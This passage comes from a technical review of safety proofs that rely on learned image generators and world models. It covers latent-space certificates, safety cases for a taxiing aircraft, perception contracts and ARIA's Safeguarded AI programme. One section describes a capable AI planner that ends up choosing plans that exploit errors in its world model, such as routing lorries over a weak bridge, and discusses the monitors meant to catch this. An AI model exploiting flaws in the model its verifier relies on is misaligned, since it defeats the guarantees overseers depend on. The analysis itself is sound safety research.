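| Facial expression | 1 | 13 | 29 | 58 | 56 |
| Clouds | 2 | 14 | 32 | 44 | 51 |
| Brightness | 1 | 18 | 35 | 49 | 54 |

For pneumonia, the figure rose from 2% at ε = 0.5 to 43% at ε = 2.0. For the ImageNet classes, which had a different latent scale, it rose from 20% at ε = 0.005 to 89% at ε = 0.02.

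The paper's motivating example is a face classifier that works within a stated number of degrees, but the paper reports all its pose results in latent units. A range of ε = 1.0 could correspond to 5 degrees or 40, so a user can't tell from the table whether the classifier is suitable for a camera mounted at an angle.

The main comparison with pixel-based training is also inconsistent. The introduction gives 25% larger pixel variations on ImageNet at a verified accuracy of 88%. The results section gives the 20% mentioned earlier, at a verified error of 88%, so only 12% of the images had certificates.

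The chest X-ray classifiers were somewhat more accurate than pixel-trained ones on 5,000 images from another collection, at 84% versus 80% for pneumonia and 86% versus 81% for oedema. The standard deviations were 3 to 5 percentage points, so these gains are uncertain.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues checked the X-ray generator in two ways. An existing pneumonia detector correctly classified 85% of the generated images at ε = 0.5 and 75% at ε = 2.0. Online workers asked to pick the real image from a pair chose correctly about half the time up to ε = 1.0, and more than 70% of the time from ε = 4.0. The workers judged realism, so an image that changed in two ways at once could still pass this test.

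They came closest to testing a latent direction's name when they changed the brightness of test images directly in the pixels. They found that 96 of 1,000 certified images could be attacked at ε = 0.5, and they regard this as evidence that the certificates hold for real pixel changes. But if the certificates covered those changes completely, no attack should have succeeded. However, they used CROWN-IBP to decide which images were attackable, and its bounds are loose enough that it can flag images on which no attack would succeed. The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the name "brightness".

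### GCert's conditions on the generator

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, tried to make each latent direction change only one thing. They point out that moving along a line between the latent vectors of two faces with different orientations, as in the head-turning test of Mirman and colleagues, may also change the person's gender. Their method, GCert, instead certifies a segment that starts at one image's latent vector z and follows a chosen direction. It requires the generator to meet two conditions, independence and continuity.

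Directions are independent if moving along one changes only the property associated with it. To find directions, GCert computes the Jacobian J(z), the matrix of how fast each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. It removes noise from JᵀJ and takes the singular vectors of the result, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they change the image.

This only partly solves the rotation problem. Suppose one unit of fog changes the pixels by a vector p and one unit of pose changes them by q. Then

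$$J^{\mathsf T}J = \begin{pmatrix} p\cdot p & p\cdot q \\ p\cdot q & q\cdot q \end{pmatrix}$$

If p and q are perpendicular and have different lengths, the singular vectors are exactly the fog and pose directions, even in a rotated latent space. But if both have length 1 and p·q = 0.5, the singular vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. These are the same 45-degree mixtures of fog and pose as before, even though they are perpendicular in latent space. Some overlap between p and q is likely, because fog and a turning sign change many of the same pixels.

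Continuity requires a constant C such that, for any two latent vectors,

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\|z-z'\| \;\le\; d\big(G(z),G(z')\big) \;\le\; C\,\|z-z'\|$$

where d is the difference in meaning between two images. Yuan and colleagues encourage this with an extra training term that keeps each intermediate image close to the end image whose latent vector is nearer.

They argue that the two conditions make the segment contain every intended change and nothing else, but the argument is weaker than they claim. A path that thickens the fog and turns the sign, both at a steady rate, satisfies the inequality, so continuity can't rule out a mix of changes. They also estimated C from 10,000 inputs, which doesn't prove that the inequality holds everywhere. GCert also uses latent directions that leave the image unchanged, for example to alter the eyes without altering the rest of a face, and these directions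 violate the left side of the inequality.

The proofs along each segment are still useful. GCert used ExactLine to find how far each of 100 handwritten digits could rotate before a classifier's prediction changed. The average was 41.1 degrees for a small fully connected network and 90.0 degrees for a deeper convolutional network trained on transformed digits. Each proof took less than four seconds.

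For face recognition, they computed bounds on the share of each segment where the network kept its answer. The average share was between 97.6% and 100% for orientation, but only between 60.3% and 69.7% for the eyes. The "eyes" category included opening them, closing them and adding glasses, so its low share can't be attributed to any one change.

They also certified that a driving network kept its steering angle in generated rain and fog. For 500 dashcam images, the percentages certified were:

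| Weather | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| Fog | 96.2 | 75.2 | 61.7 |

The weight controls the strength of the effect on a scale from 0 to 1, which isn't converted to rainfall or visibility. Each type of weather had its own generator, which learned from two sets of photographs, such as sunny and rainy ones. The two sets didn't have to show the same places. The generator could also learn anything else that differed between them, such as headlights, as part of the rain effect.

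### Testing what a direction changes

A test needs some way to measure the real-world factors in an image. Let e be a perfect measurement of every factor except fog. Shu and colleagues' definition of a restricted coordinate then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|e\big(G(z_{\text{fog}}, z_{\text{rest}})\big) - e\big(G(z'_{\text{fog}}, z_{\text{rest}})\big)\big\|^2 = 0$$

In words, we draw the other coordinates once and the fog coordinate twice, and check that the two images differ only in fog. For consistency, we keep the fog coordinate fixed, redraw the others, and check that the fog stays the same. In practice, e might be a pose estimator or a person, and either can make mistakes.

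Yuan and colleagues ran tests like these for geometric changes, using the smallest rectangle around each object. For example, moving an object did not change its size or rotation. The method couldn't separate shearing from rotation or scaling, because shearing also changes the rectangle's size and angle. They say no automatic check was feasible for changes such as opening the eyes, so the evidence for those names is mainly visual.

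Locatello and colleagues compared six numerical scores for disentanglement. Five tended to agree, though how closely they agreed varied between data sets. All six need many labels or the true model that produced the images. A developer with that many labels could probably make better use of them in training.

A direction can have a good average score even if its meaning changes from one latent vector to another. GCert computes its directions from the Jacobian at one latent vector, so the same direction may change a different feature further along the segment. A direction that adds fog to an open road might only dim the lamps in a tunnel if the training data contained no foggy tunnels. A developer should therefore test each direction on many starting images and at the ends of the certified range, and report the largest unwanted change as well as the average.

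### When a mixed region is still useful

A proof over a mixed region still holds for every image in the region, even though the region's name is wrong. For some regions, the mixing does no harm. For example, rotating the axes doesn't change a latent ball centred on zero, so a certificate for the whole ball covers the same images whether or not the coordinates are disentangled. The developer can then claim robustness to all the variation in the ball without naming any coordinate.

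The same approach can work for a box. In the rotated example, letting both u₁ and u₂ vary from −1 to 1 covers every combination of fog and pose with both values between −0.71 and 0.71. But this region has twice the area of the square the developer wanted, and it includes fog up to 1.41. The extra images make the proof harder, and the excess grows quickly with the number of mixed coordinates.

The reply fails for a claim about one factor. A buyer who reads "robust to fog" will use the classifier on foggy signs that face the camera, but the segment along u₁ contains no such images. Wu and colleagues trained a separate generator for each type of change. Training one on pairs of images that differ only in fog avoids having to find a fog direction.

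## Arguing in a safety case that the generator is adequate

A developer seeking approval for a controller has to convince a regulator that every premise behind the controller's certificate holds, including those a verifier cannot check. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe as a defensible argument, with evidence, for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases.

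### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with one top claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test report or a proof, can support each one directly. Developers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format with separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions.

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, such as a photograph that the controller misreads when the claim is that it reads every photograph correctly. Others cast doubt on whether the evidence supports the claim, such as the discovery that the test images were in the training set. This second kind is easy to overlook because the test results don't change. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim.

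### A worked argument for a taxiing aircraft

Suppose the top claim is that an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second at one airport, in daylight and on a dry surface, stays on the runway. The runway is 24 metres wide. The controller estimates the position of a point on the aircraft, and the wheels are up to 1.5 metres to either side of that point. Keeping the point within 10 metres of the centre line therefore keeps the wheels at least half a metre from the runway's edge.

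| Sub-claim | Evidence that would count | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof: no sequence of generated images takes the aircraft beyond 10 metres | Reachability analysis over every starting state and every z in Z | The team retrained the controller after the analysis | Repeat the analysis on the deployed weights |
| Coverage: every camera image in the conditions that Z represents is within ε of one generated for the same state | Distances from a random sample of real images to the nearest generated ones | The sample came from the same three days as the training images | Have another team collect images on other days |
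| Margin: the aircraft also stays within 10 metres if the images differ from generated ones by up to ε | A proof that includes the pixel disturbance | The proof used an ε of 0.1, but one real image was 0.3 away | Repeat the proof with a larger ε or improve the generator |
| Label validity: the recorded positions are right, and 10 metres is a safe limit | A runway survey and a calibration of the positioning equipment | The receiver was 0.6 metres to one side of the point it was supposed to track | Correct the positions, retrain the generator and repeat the proof |
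| Meaning: Z represents all the daylight, dry conditions in the claim | A log of weather and sun angle for the images used to choose Z | No image shows the sun less than 20 degrees above the horizon | Collect low-sun images or exclude low sun from the claim |

The misplaced receiver shows why the recorded positions need their own evidence. If the analysis puts the aircraft 10 metres from the centre line, it could be at 10.6 metres, with its outer wheel at 12.1 metres and so off the runway. The coverage test wouldn't reveal this if the same receiver had recorded the positions for the test images.

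A certain proof can't make up for doubts about the other claims. Suppose a reviewer fully accepts the proof and margin claims and is 95% confident in each of coverage, label validity and meaning. The three 5% doubts could add up, so the reviewer can justify only 85% confidence that all three hold.

Narrowing the claim is often the easiest way to answer a defeater, but someone has to enforce the restriction. If the claim excludes low sun, for example, the crew needs a rule for when not to use the controller. The developer could also add a safety monitor, a separate mechanism that checks for perception failures during operation. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), measures taken before deployment are often not enough to assure systems that depend on learned perception.

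A monitor for the taxiing aircraft could search for a generated image within ε of each camera frame and alert the pilot when it finds none. But the coverage claim requires an image generated for the same position and heading as the frame, and the monitor doesn't have that information. It might match a frame taken 3 metres left of the centre line with an image generated for 1 metre left. To prevent this, the monitor would need a second source of position, such as satellite navigation. The developer would also have to show that the pilot has time to take over after an alert.

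### When the generator and the controller share a gap

Suppose the generator can't reproduce 5% of the conditions in which the aircraft operates, and the controller fails in 5% of them. If the two problems were independent, they would coincide in about 0.25% of conditions. If both networks were trained on the same photographs, and none showed a wet runway, they could coincide in the full 5%. These conditions are the most dangerous for the safety case because the generator can't produce images that would reveal the controller's failures.

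Synthetic data can create the same problem. In the road-sign example of Paterson and colleagues, the developers have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones to their data. They also alter existing images to make difficult test cases when they can't get real ones. Both steps are reasonable by themselves, but if one generator made the training images, the test images and the images in the proof, a mistake in how it draws rain would affect all three, and the test results would still agree with the proof.

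As a check, the developer can repeat the proof with a second generator, trained on a separate collection of images so that it is less likely to have the same gaps. Using a different architecture also makes the same kind of mode collapse less likely. The developer can also test the first generator's coverage by generating many images with the second and measuring how far each is from the nearest image the first can produce. A large distance may indicate a gap, but someone has to check that the image is realistic.

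For a controller, two separate proofs, one for each generator, cover only runs in which every image comes from the same generator. Neither covers a run whose images resemble the first generator's at one moment and the second's at the next. The developer can fix this by computing a range of steering commands for each cell with each generator, then using a range that contains both in a single reachability analysis.

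A separately collected test set is stronger evidence than a second generator because it consists of real images. A different team should collect it on different days and measure the aircraft's position with different equipment. Paterson and colleagues require verification data to be independent of development and recommend collecting it with an adversarial mindset, so that it over-represents difficult but realistic cases.

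That advice conflicts with the statistical limits on coverage described earlier, which require a random sample of the conditions in use. If a team deliberately collects images of glare and worn paint, the share of uncovered images in its set is a poor estimate of how often they occur in service. The developer therefore needs a random sample to estimate the rate and a separate set of difficult images to look for defeaters. Once the developer uses either set to improve the generator, that set is no longer independent, and the next version must be tested on new images.

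The safety case also needs a record of generator versions. If a developer measures coverage with version 3, retrains the generator to remove some artefacts, and runs the proof with version 4, the coverage result and the proof concern different sets of images. For each result, the record should identify the exact weights of both networks, the training data, Z, ε and the verifier's settings.

The record should also include failed proofs. If a developer tries 20 generators and reports only the one that led to a proof, the proof may have succeeded because that generator leaves out the difficult images. A reviewer who sees the 19 failures can ask whether their counterexamples were realistic.

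### What current guidance asks for

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes the University of York's method for building safety cases for machine learning. The centre says industry has used AMLAS since 2022, and it lists example safety cases for satellite wildfire detection and pedestrian emergency braking. Paterson and colleagues published the method in a journal in 2025. The method has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, each with a template for part of the argument. AMLAS covers the machine-learning component, and Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give separate advice for the whole system in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*.

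AMLAS requires data to be relevant to the place and equipment where the system will operate, complete with respect to the stated conditions, accurately labelled, and balanced between classes. In the road-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads don't use. They also have to justify using images from a different camera.

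Besides the proof itself, AMLAS requires developers who use formal verification to justify that the mathematical property captures the intent of the safety requirement, and to argue that the formal model sufficiently represents both the network and its operating environment. Paterson and colleagues warn that formal verification doesn't yet scale to many of the networks used in industry, and that small-perturbation guarantees can lose their real-world meaning.

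Their fog example comes closest to a generator-based proof. The tool DeepCert joins a model of fog to the network and checks how much fog the network can tolerate. In their illustration, performance falls below the requirement when the fog level exceeds 0.5, and they suggest that the developers may claim robustness if normal operation stays below that level. That claim is reasonable only if someone has established what visibility a level of 0.5 corresponds to and that the modelled fog resembles real fog. The example gives no evidence for either.

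In aviation, most of the guidance is still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its position in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. It published Issue 2 of its AI Concept Paper in March 2024 and proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07). On 3 June 2026, it published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for ten weeks of comments. EASA describes the new issue as extending the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

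EASA wants evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask how developers selected and labelled their data, whether the data are representative, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the learned component must work, also has to guide how developers select, collect and prepare their data.

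ISO/IEC 42119-3, a draft international specification on testing AI, also covers both simulation and proof. The standards distributor iTeh describes the draft in its catalogue as covering formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which complement traditional testing but don't replace it.

Neither the verification stage of AMLAS nor EASA's September paper has specific requirements for a learned generator that replaces the camera in a proof. AMLAS does list GAN-generated scenes among its examples of test evidence. The 2025 EASA proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and the trade publication Unmanned Airspace reports that the agency will later extend the framework to generative AI. That extension may concern generative models on board an aircraft rather than those developers use to check other networks.

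Some existing requirements seem to apply anyway. Under AMLAS, the generator is presumably part of the formal model, so the developer would have to argue that it represents the operating environment, which is close to the coverage premise. Under EASA's September paper, an AI-based tool that an approved organisation uses may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Otherwise, if people rely on its outputs, it should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. If a regulator treated the generator as such a tool, the developer would probably have to qualify it, because nobody can check every image it produces.

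### Perception contracts as another way to divide the argument

A perception contract states how accurate a network's estimates must be for the controller to work safely. In the runway problem, it might require every position estimate to be within 0.5 metres of the true position and every heading estimate within 1 degree. The developer can then prove that the aircraft is safe with any estimates within those limits, and separately check that the network's estimates stay within them.

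*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract M as a function from each true state to a set of possible estimates. Let A be a set of safe states that the aircraft should never leave and E the surroundings in which it operates. With h(s, ω) as the camera image, D as the aircraft's motion and φ as the steering rule, the two parts of the argument are

$$f(h(s,\omega)) \in M(s) \quad \text{for all } s \in A,\ \omega \in E$$

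$$D(s, \varphi(y)) \in A \quad \text{for all } s \in A,\ y \in M(s)$$

The second statement contains no images. With the steering rule described earlier, the contract limits the error in the steering command to

$$0.74 \times 0.5 + 0.44 \times 1 = 0.81 \text{ degrees}$$

If both errors stayed at their limits in the same direction, the aircraft would settle about 1.1 metres from the centre line. A full analysis must also cover errors that change over time, but it involves only two state variables and two errors, far fewer variables than an analysis of a generator and a perception network.

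The first statement is much harder to establish because it covers every real image. Researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, but data can only show that the network met the contract on the images tested. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) use an algorithm that adjusts a contract to fit both the data and the safety requirement. They applied it to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates, and found states and conditions in which each can operate safely. The method can also find conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. Because these conditions are physical, nobody has to interpret latent coordinates.

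Contracts can also work in the opposite direction. During operation, the controller has the network's estimate but not the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore describes a function that takes an estimate and returns a limit on its error. The controller can then keep a larger safety margin when the limit is large. Because the function is learned from data, it also has to be tested on conditions outside that data.

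A developer doesn't have to choose between a contract and a generator. A verifier can prove the contract for generated images:

$$f(G(s,z)) \in M(s) \quad \text{for all } s \in A,\ z \in Z$$

This is probably a better way to divide the argument for the taxiing aircraft than putting the generator in the whole closed-loop proof. The proof about the aircraft's motion no longer depends on the generator. The developer only has to recheck the contract after retraining the perception network, and can test it directly on any real photograph with a known position. Fixed error limits may be too cautious, though, because they allow the worst position and heading errors to occur together even if the network never makes both at once. A proof with the full composed network might therefore succeed where one that relies on the contract fails.

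### Does the proof add anything to large-scale simulation?

The best argument for simulation is that it can use a more complete model of the world. The runway generator learned from 10,000 simulator images, so it can't provide any evidence about real runways beyond what the simulator provides. A developer could run the controller in the simulator itself, with more weather conditions and without the generator's errors. Simulation also works with perception networks that are too large to verify.

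Simulator testing can produce a lot of evidence for the same computing time. The two-step taxiing analysis described earlier took 3,955 hours. In that time, a simulator running in real time could complete about 356,000 runs along a 200-metre stretch at 5 metres per second. If these runs were independent and the aircraft stayed on the runway in all of them, the developer could be 95% confident that the aircraft would leave the runway in fewer than about 1 in 119,000 runs under the same conditions. The one-step analysis took only 51 hours, enough for about 4,600 runs, so the comparison depends a good deal on how precise the proof has to be.

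However, random simulation is bad at finding failures that require an unusual sequence of events. As in the earlier fog-bank example, independent draws for each image would almost never produce ten misleading images in a row, but in operation a low sun could cause such a sequence on every run that evening. A reachability analysis includes any such sequence the generator can produce from Z.

A good tester would supplement independent random draws, for example by keeping the lighting fixed throughout a run or by using falsification, which searches for inputs that make the system fail. But *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes falsification among the methods that give weaker guarantees than formal verification.

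Cai and colleagues accept that safety with a generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, but argue that their method offers an analysis beyond simulation and tests. This modest claim is right, because a proof adds assurance about combinations of states and latent vectors that nobody simulated, and a failed proof can give the developer a specific case to replay in the simulator.

However, a reviewer shouldn't count the proof and the simulation as independent evidence about the real runway if both come from the same simulator. If the simulator draws wet concrete incorrectly, the generator will probably learn the same mistake, and more computation on the proof or the simulation won't correct it. A developer who has both results but few photographs from the actual aircraft would do better to spend the next part of the budget collecting more.

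## Generator-based verification as a precedent for safety proofs with world models

A much broader proposal for making advanced AI safe also combines a proof with a model that the proof takes for granted. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and 14 other researchers described a family of approaches that they call guaranteed safe AI. Each approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
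- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Nora Ammann, one of the 17, now directs a British research programme with related aims. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis, suggests a specification that limits how much more likely harm becomes if the system acts than if it does nothing. With W as the world model and δ as the permitted increase, one could write this as

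$$P_W(\text{harm} \mid \text{system acts}) \;\le\; P_W(\text{harm} \mid \text{system does nothing}) + \delta$$

Both probabilities are calculated within W. If W leaves out a way the system could cause harm, the left side is too low, and the proof can succeed for a dangerous system.

### The runway proof in the same terms

The taxiing aircraft fits this scheme closely:

| Guaranteed safe AI | Taxiing aircraft |
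|---|---|
| AI system | The controller |
| World model | The generator, its latent region and the formula for the aircraft's motion |
| Safety specification | The aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centre line |
| Verifier | Reachability analysis with a network verifier |
| Unproved premise | The camera and the aircraft behave as the model allows |

This comparison is an inference, since Ammann's thesis discusses neural controllers but does not use image generators as an example. The two fields share some vocabulary, as two of the papers described earlier call their learned camera models "world models".

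The coverage premise also has a direct counterpart. Let F(s, a) be the real state that follows when the system takes action a in state s, and let W(s, a) be the set of next states that the model allows. The proof carries over to the real system if

$$F(s,a) \in W(s,a)$$

for every state the system could reach and every action it could take there. The argument is the same induction as before. When the system chooses its actions from camera images, the model must also allow every image the camera could record in each state, which brings back the original coverage premise.

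The specification is easy to write for a runway. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, a language for requirements about quantities that change over time. With p as the distance from the centre line in metres, the rule for one minute of taxiing is

$$\Box_{[0,60]}\,\big(10 - |p| \ge 0\big)$$

The box means "at every moment in this interval". The logic also measures how strongly a run satisfies the rule, and this measure plays the same role as a classifier's margin. If the aircraft's greatest distance from the centre line is 7 metres, the result is 3 metres.

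Nobody has a comparable formula for "no serious harm to people". Someone has to decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. Ammann treats this as a social question as well as a technical one, and her programme includes research on how the people affected could deliberate about these choices.

### Why the precedent is encouraging

Generator-based verification turns a vague worry about realism into a claim that evidence can refute. Katz and colleagues, for example, used their recall metric to help reject a runway generator whose images lacked the centre-line dashes. Failed proofs can also expose faults in the generator or the downstream network.

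A world model can improve in the same way. Suppose a model of a power grid assumes that the frequency never falls faster than 0.5 hertz per second after a power station disconnects, but engineers later record a fall of 0.8 hertz per second. They can correct the limit and run the proof again. If it fails, they learn that the earlier proof depended on the mistake. Without a written limit to compare with the recording, they might not have realized that it mattered.

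Some world models should also be easier to justify than an image generator. A grid model can use known physical laws and a modest number of measured quantities, and it doesn't have to reproduce visual details such as wet concrete.

### Why it is also discouraging

The successful proofs are for small systems. The runway controller reads 128 pixels, and its generator has two latent variables. Even so, the studies of that runway measured coverage on sampled images but did not prove it. A general AI system would need a model of far more than one runway, and the evidence for that model would presumably have larger gaps.

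Ammann hopes that AI agents will help with the proofs by searching for neural certificates, which are learned functions whose existence implies that a system has a required property. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number that falls at each step until the system reaches its target. If a controller halves a vehicle's distance x from the lane centre at every step, |x| is such a function, and checking it takes one line of algebra instead of a grid of cells. Checking a certificate for a real controller is usually much easier than finding one, which can be very hard.

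However, a Lyapunov function that works for a mistaken model of the vehicle proves nothing about the real one. Better proof search would not correct the model, and Ammann accepts that as proofs scale up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Such tools could be valuable, but if an AI system also helps to write the model, its developers have to consider what it may have left out, because a proof checker can't detect hazards missing from the model.

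### Predicting motion and people

An image generator only has to produce the view from each state, but a world model also has to predict the next state, so its errors can build up. Suppose its prediction is wrong by up to 0.1 units at each step. If the real system halves any difference between two states at every step, the accumulated error stays below 0.2 units. If the system instead enlarges differences by 20% per step, the error can reach about 19 units after 20 steps. A model accurate enough for braking may therefore be too inaccurate for planning a week ahead.

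People are harder to model than vehicles. Suppose a delivery robot's world model allows a pedestrian to walk at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. After five seconds she could be anywhere within 10 metres, so the robot may have no provably safe route along the pavement. A proof becomes possible if the model assumes that she keeps walking straight ahead, but that assumption fails if she turns round.

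Ammann wants the programme's modelling language to include Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can reliably put probabilities on. A model could then leave the pedestrian's choice open instead of inventing a probability for it. The trade-off remains, because the more choices the model leaves open, the more often the proof will fail.

The problem gets worse when the system acts by giving advice or sending messages. Physics limits how far a pedestrian can walk in five seconds, but there is no similar limit on what people might do after reading what the system writes.

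### A system that finds the model's mistakes

A capable planner can end up choosing plans because the world model is wrong about them, whereas fog is no more likely to form where a generator renders it poorly.

Suppose an AI system plans lorry routes, and the verifier accepts any plan with a low enough risk in the world model. The model wrongly allows heavy lorries over one weak bridge. A plan picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using the bridge, but a planner that compares a million plans will find about 100 that do, and these may look the fastest because they avoid a long detour. If so, the planner will probably choose one of them, even if it has no intention of deceiving anyone.

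The condition F(s, a) ∈ W(s, a) would rule this out, because it covers every action regardless of how the system selects it. Evidence from samples gives much less protection. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen routes all match the model, that is almost no evidence that the model is right about the route that ranks first in a search of a million. The developer would have to test the model on the plans the system prefers, and test it again whenever the system improves.

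Perception has a milder version of the problem. Ma and colleagues trained their controllers to get better safety bounds with a particular generator, which could favour controllers that happen to suit that generator's mistakes. But a steering controller has only a few ways to exploit a mistake, while a general planner may have many.

As an additional defence, Ammann proposes monitoring software that would check during operation whether new observations fit the mathematical model and alert people to anomalies that could affect safety. For physical systems, she describes combining a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the combination. This is a good defence when the backup can still recover. An operator may be able to return a power grid to a simpler controller in time, but switching controllers won't help if the lorry is already on the weak bridge when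 the monitor detects the mistake.

### Bounding the error of learned latent dynamics

Proofs about a learned model can also fail because the model's own dynamics are wrong. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) write that earlier latent-space methods often work well in practice but typically lack correctness guarantees, so a system can pass verification without meeting its requirements. According to them, a 2025 method by Nakamura and others has no guarantee for its learned dynamics, and a 2025 theory by Lutkus and others allows correct reasoning about latent dynamics but has no sound way to define which part of the latent space to analyse.

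Their own method compresses the system's state x into a shorter latent vector z = E(x) and does the verification there. The compression creates a difficulty, because two states with the same latent vector may behave differently. In their example, the state is a pair of numbers (x, y), the next state is (x + y, 0.1x − y), and the encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y. The next value of z is then 1.1x. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have z = 1, but z becomes 1.1 for one and 0 for the other. The latent dynamics therefore have to return a set:

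$$g(z) = \{E(F(x)) : E(x) = z\}$$

Here F(x) is the real next state, with the controller's action included. Reed and colleagues learn g from recorded pairs of states with a Gaussian process, a method that gives each prediction μ an uncertainty σ, which is small near the data. They add a hidden variable c to distinguish states that share a latent vector. For each latent coordinate, a slightly simplified version of their main bound is

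$$g(z) \subseteq \big[\min_c \mu(z,c) - e(z),\ \ \max_c \mu(z,c) + e(z)\big], \qquad e(z) = B\,\max_c \sigma(z,c)$$

The constant B limits how complicated the true function can be. For example, if the prediction for a coordinate ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 as c varies, the largest σ is 0.01, and B is 5, then the coordinate's next value lies between 0.15 and 0.45.

The rest of the analysis follows cells and their successors, as in the runway proof, but in the latent space. A cell passes if every path from it reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region. The result applies to every real state that the encoder maps into that cell, so the proof needs no decoder.

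The goal and the unsafe regions are sets of real states, so Reed and colleagues must translate them into latent space. For an unsafe region, they sample points, encode them, take the convex hull and enlarge it enough to contain the whole encoded region with a chosen probability. For the goal, they keep only latent vectors that no state outside the goal can produce. They report at least 99.99% confidence in the results, but this figure covers the sampling of regions, not the assumptions behind the error bound.

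The bound assumes that B is large enough and that the true function belongs to a particular mathematical class. In the experiments, this class contains only very smooth functions. Reed and colleagues point out that functions in the class can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, and they treat their proof as applying to the approximation. This is not enough by itself, because the approximation may need a much larger B than the analysis used, and the computed interval would then be too narrow. The smoothness assumption therefore plays much the same role as coverage in a generator-based proof.

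The examples are small. These are averages over five runs:

| System | Numbers in the state | Latent numbers | Share of latent space proved | Time to build the cell model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating system | 3 | 2 | 99.999% | 8 min |
| The same system with redundant measurements | 6 | 2 | 100% | 30 min |
| The same, with an obstacle | 6 | 2 | 47% | 70 min |
| Robot with 24 range readings | 26 | 2 | 48% | 104 min |

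Compression clearly helped. When Reed and colleagues analyzed the six-number system without it, the only states that a 51-minute run proved would reach the goal were those already there.

In the robot example, two of the 26 numbers give the robot's position, and the other 24 are distances to nearby obstacles, like laser scanner readings. The obstacles and the goal stay fixed, so the position determines all the readings, which makes the example less complex than most problems with 26 variables. The learned latent space looked like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. The readings also jump when a beam passes the edge of an obstacle, so the true dynamics are not continuous. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the hidden variable lets a continuous model cover the jumps, though with wider sets.

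None of the examples uses camera images, and the authors list random noise as an open problem. The 2026 stochastic camera model described earlier handles images, but the evidence that it matches the camera comes from held-out frames. So neither study combines realistic images with a proved limit on how far the model can differ from the world.

### ARIA's move towards software

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the United Kingdom. The programme began in mid-2024. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

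The programme has since stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning work, and ARIA has moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway.

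ARIA also dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. An earlier version of its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, said that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The agency decided to focus on cybersecurity but let existing application projects run to their scheduled end. One funded team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Those models resemble the world models of the 2024 proposal much more closely than verified software does.

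By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper was less likely, and the programme's aim had become to make society more resilient. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about possible attacks. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner tries to break each verified system.

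HACMS, an American programme cited by Ammann, is a good precedent for this. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But it is easier to prove things about software than about a camera's view of a runway, because a program's meaning can be written down exactly and doesn't have to be learned from photographs. A proof about software can still rest on a false assumption about the hardware or the attacker, and the separate partner's attacks test those assumptions on the finished system.

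Success in cybersecurity would therefore be little evidence of whether a learned model of the physical world is good enough for a safety proof. The change of direction isn't evidence against such models either, because ARIA's reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of better security. Ammann still wants to extend the work to areas such as energy and transport, and is considering another call for applications in 2027, but the programme is due to finish at the end of that year.
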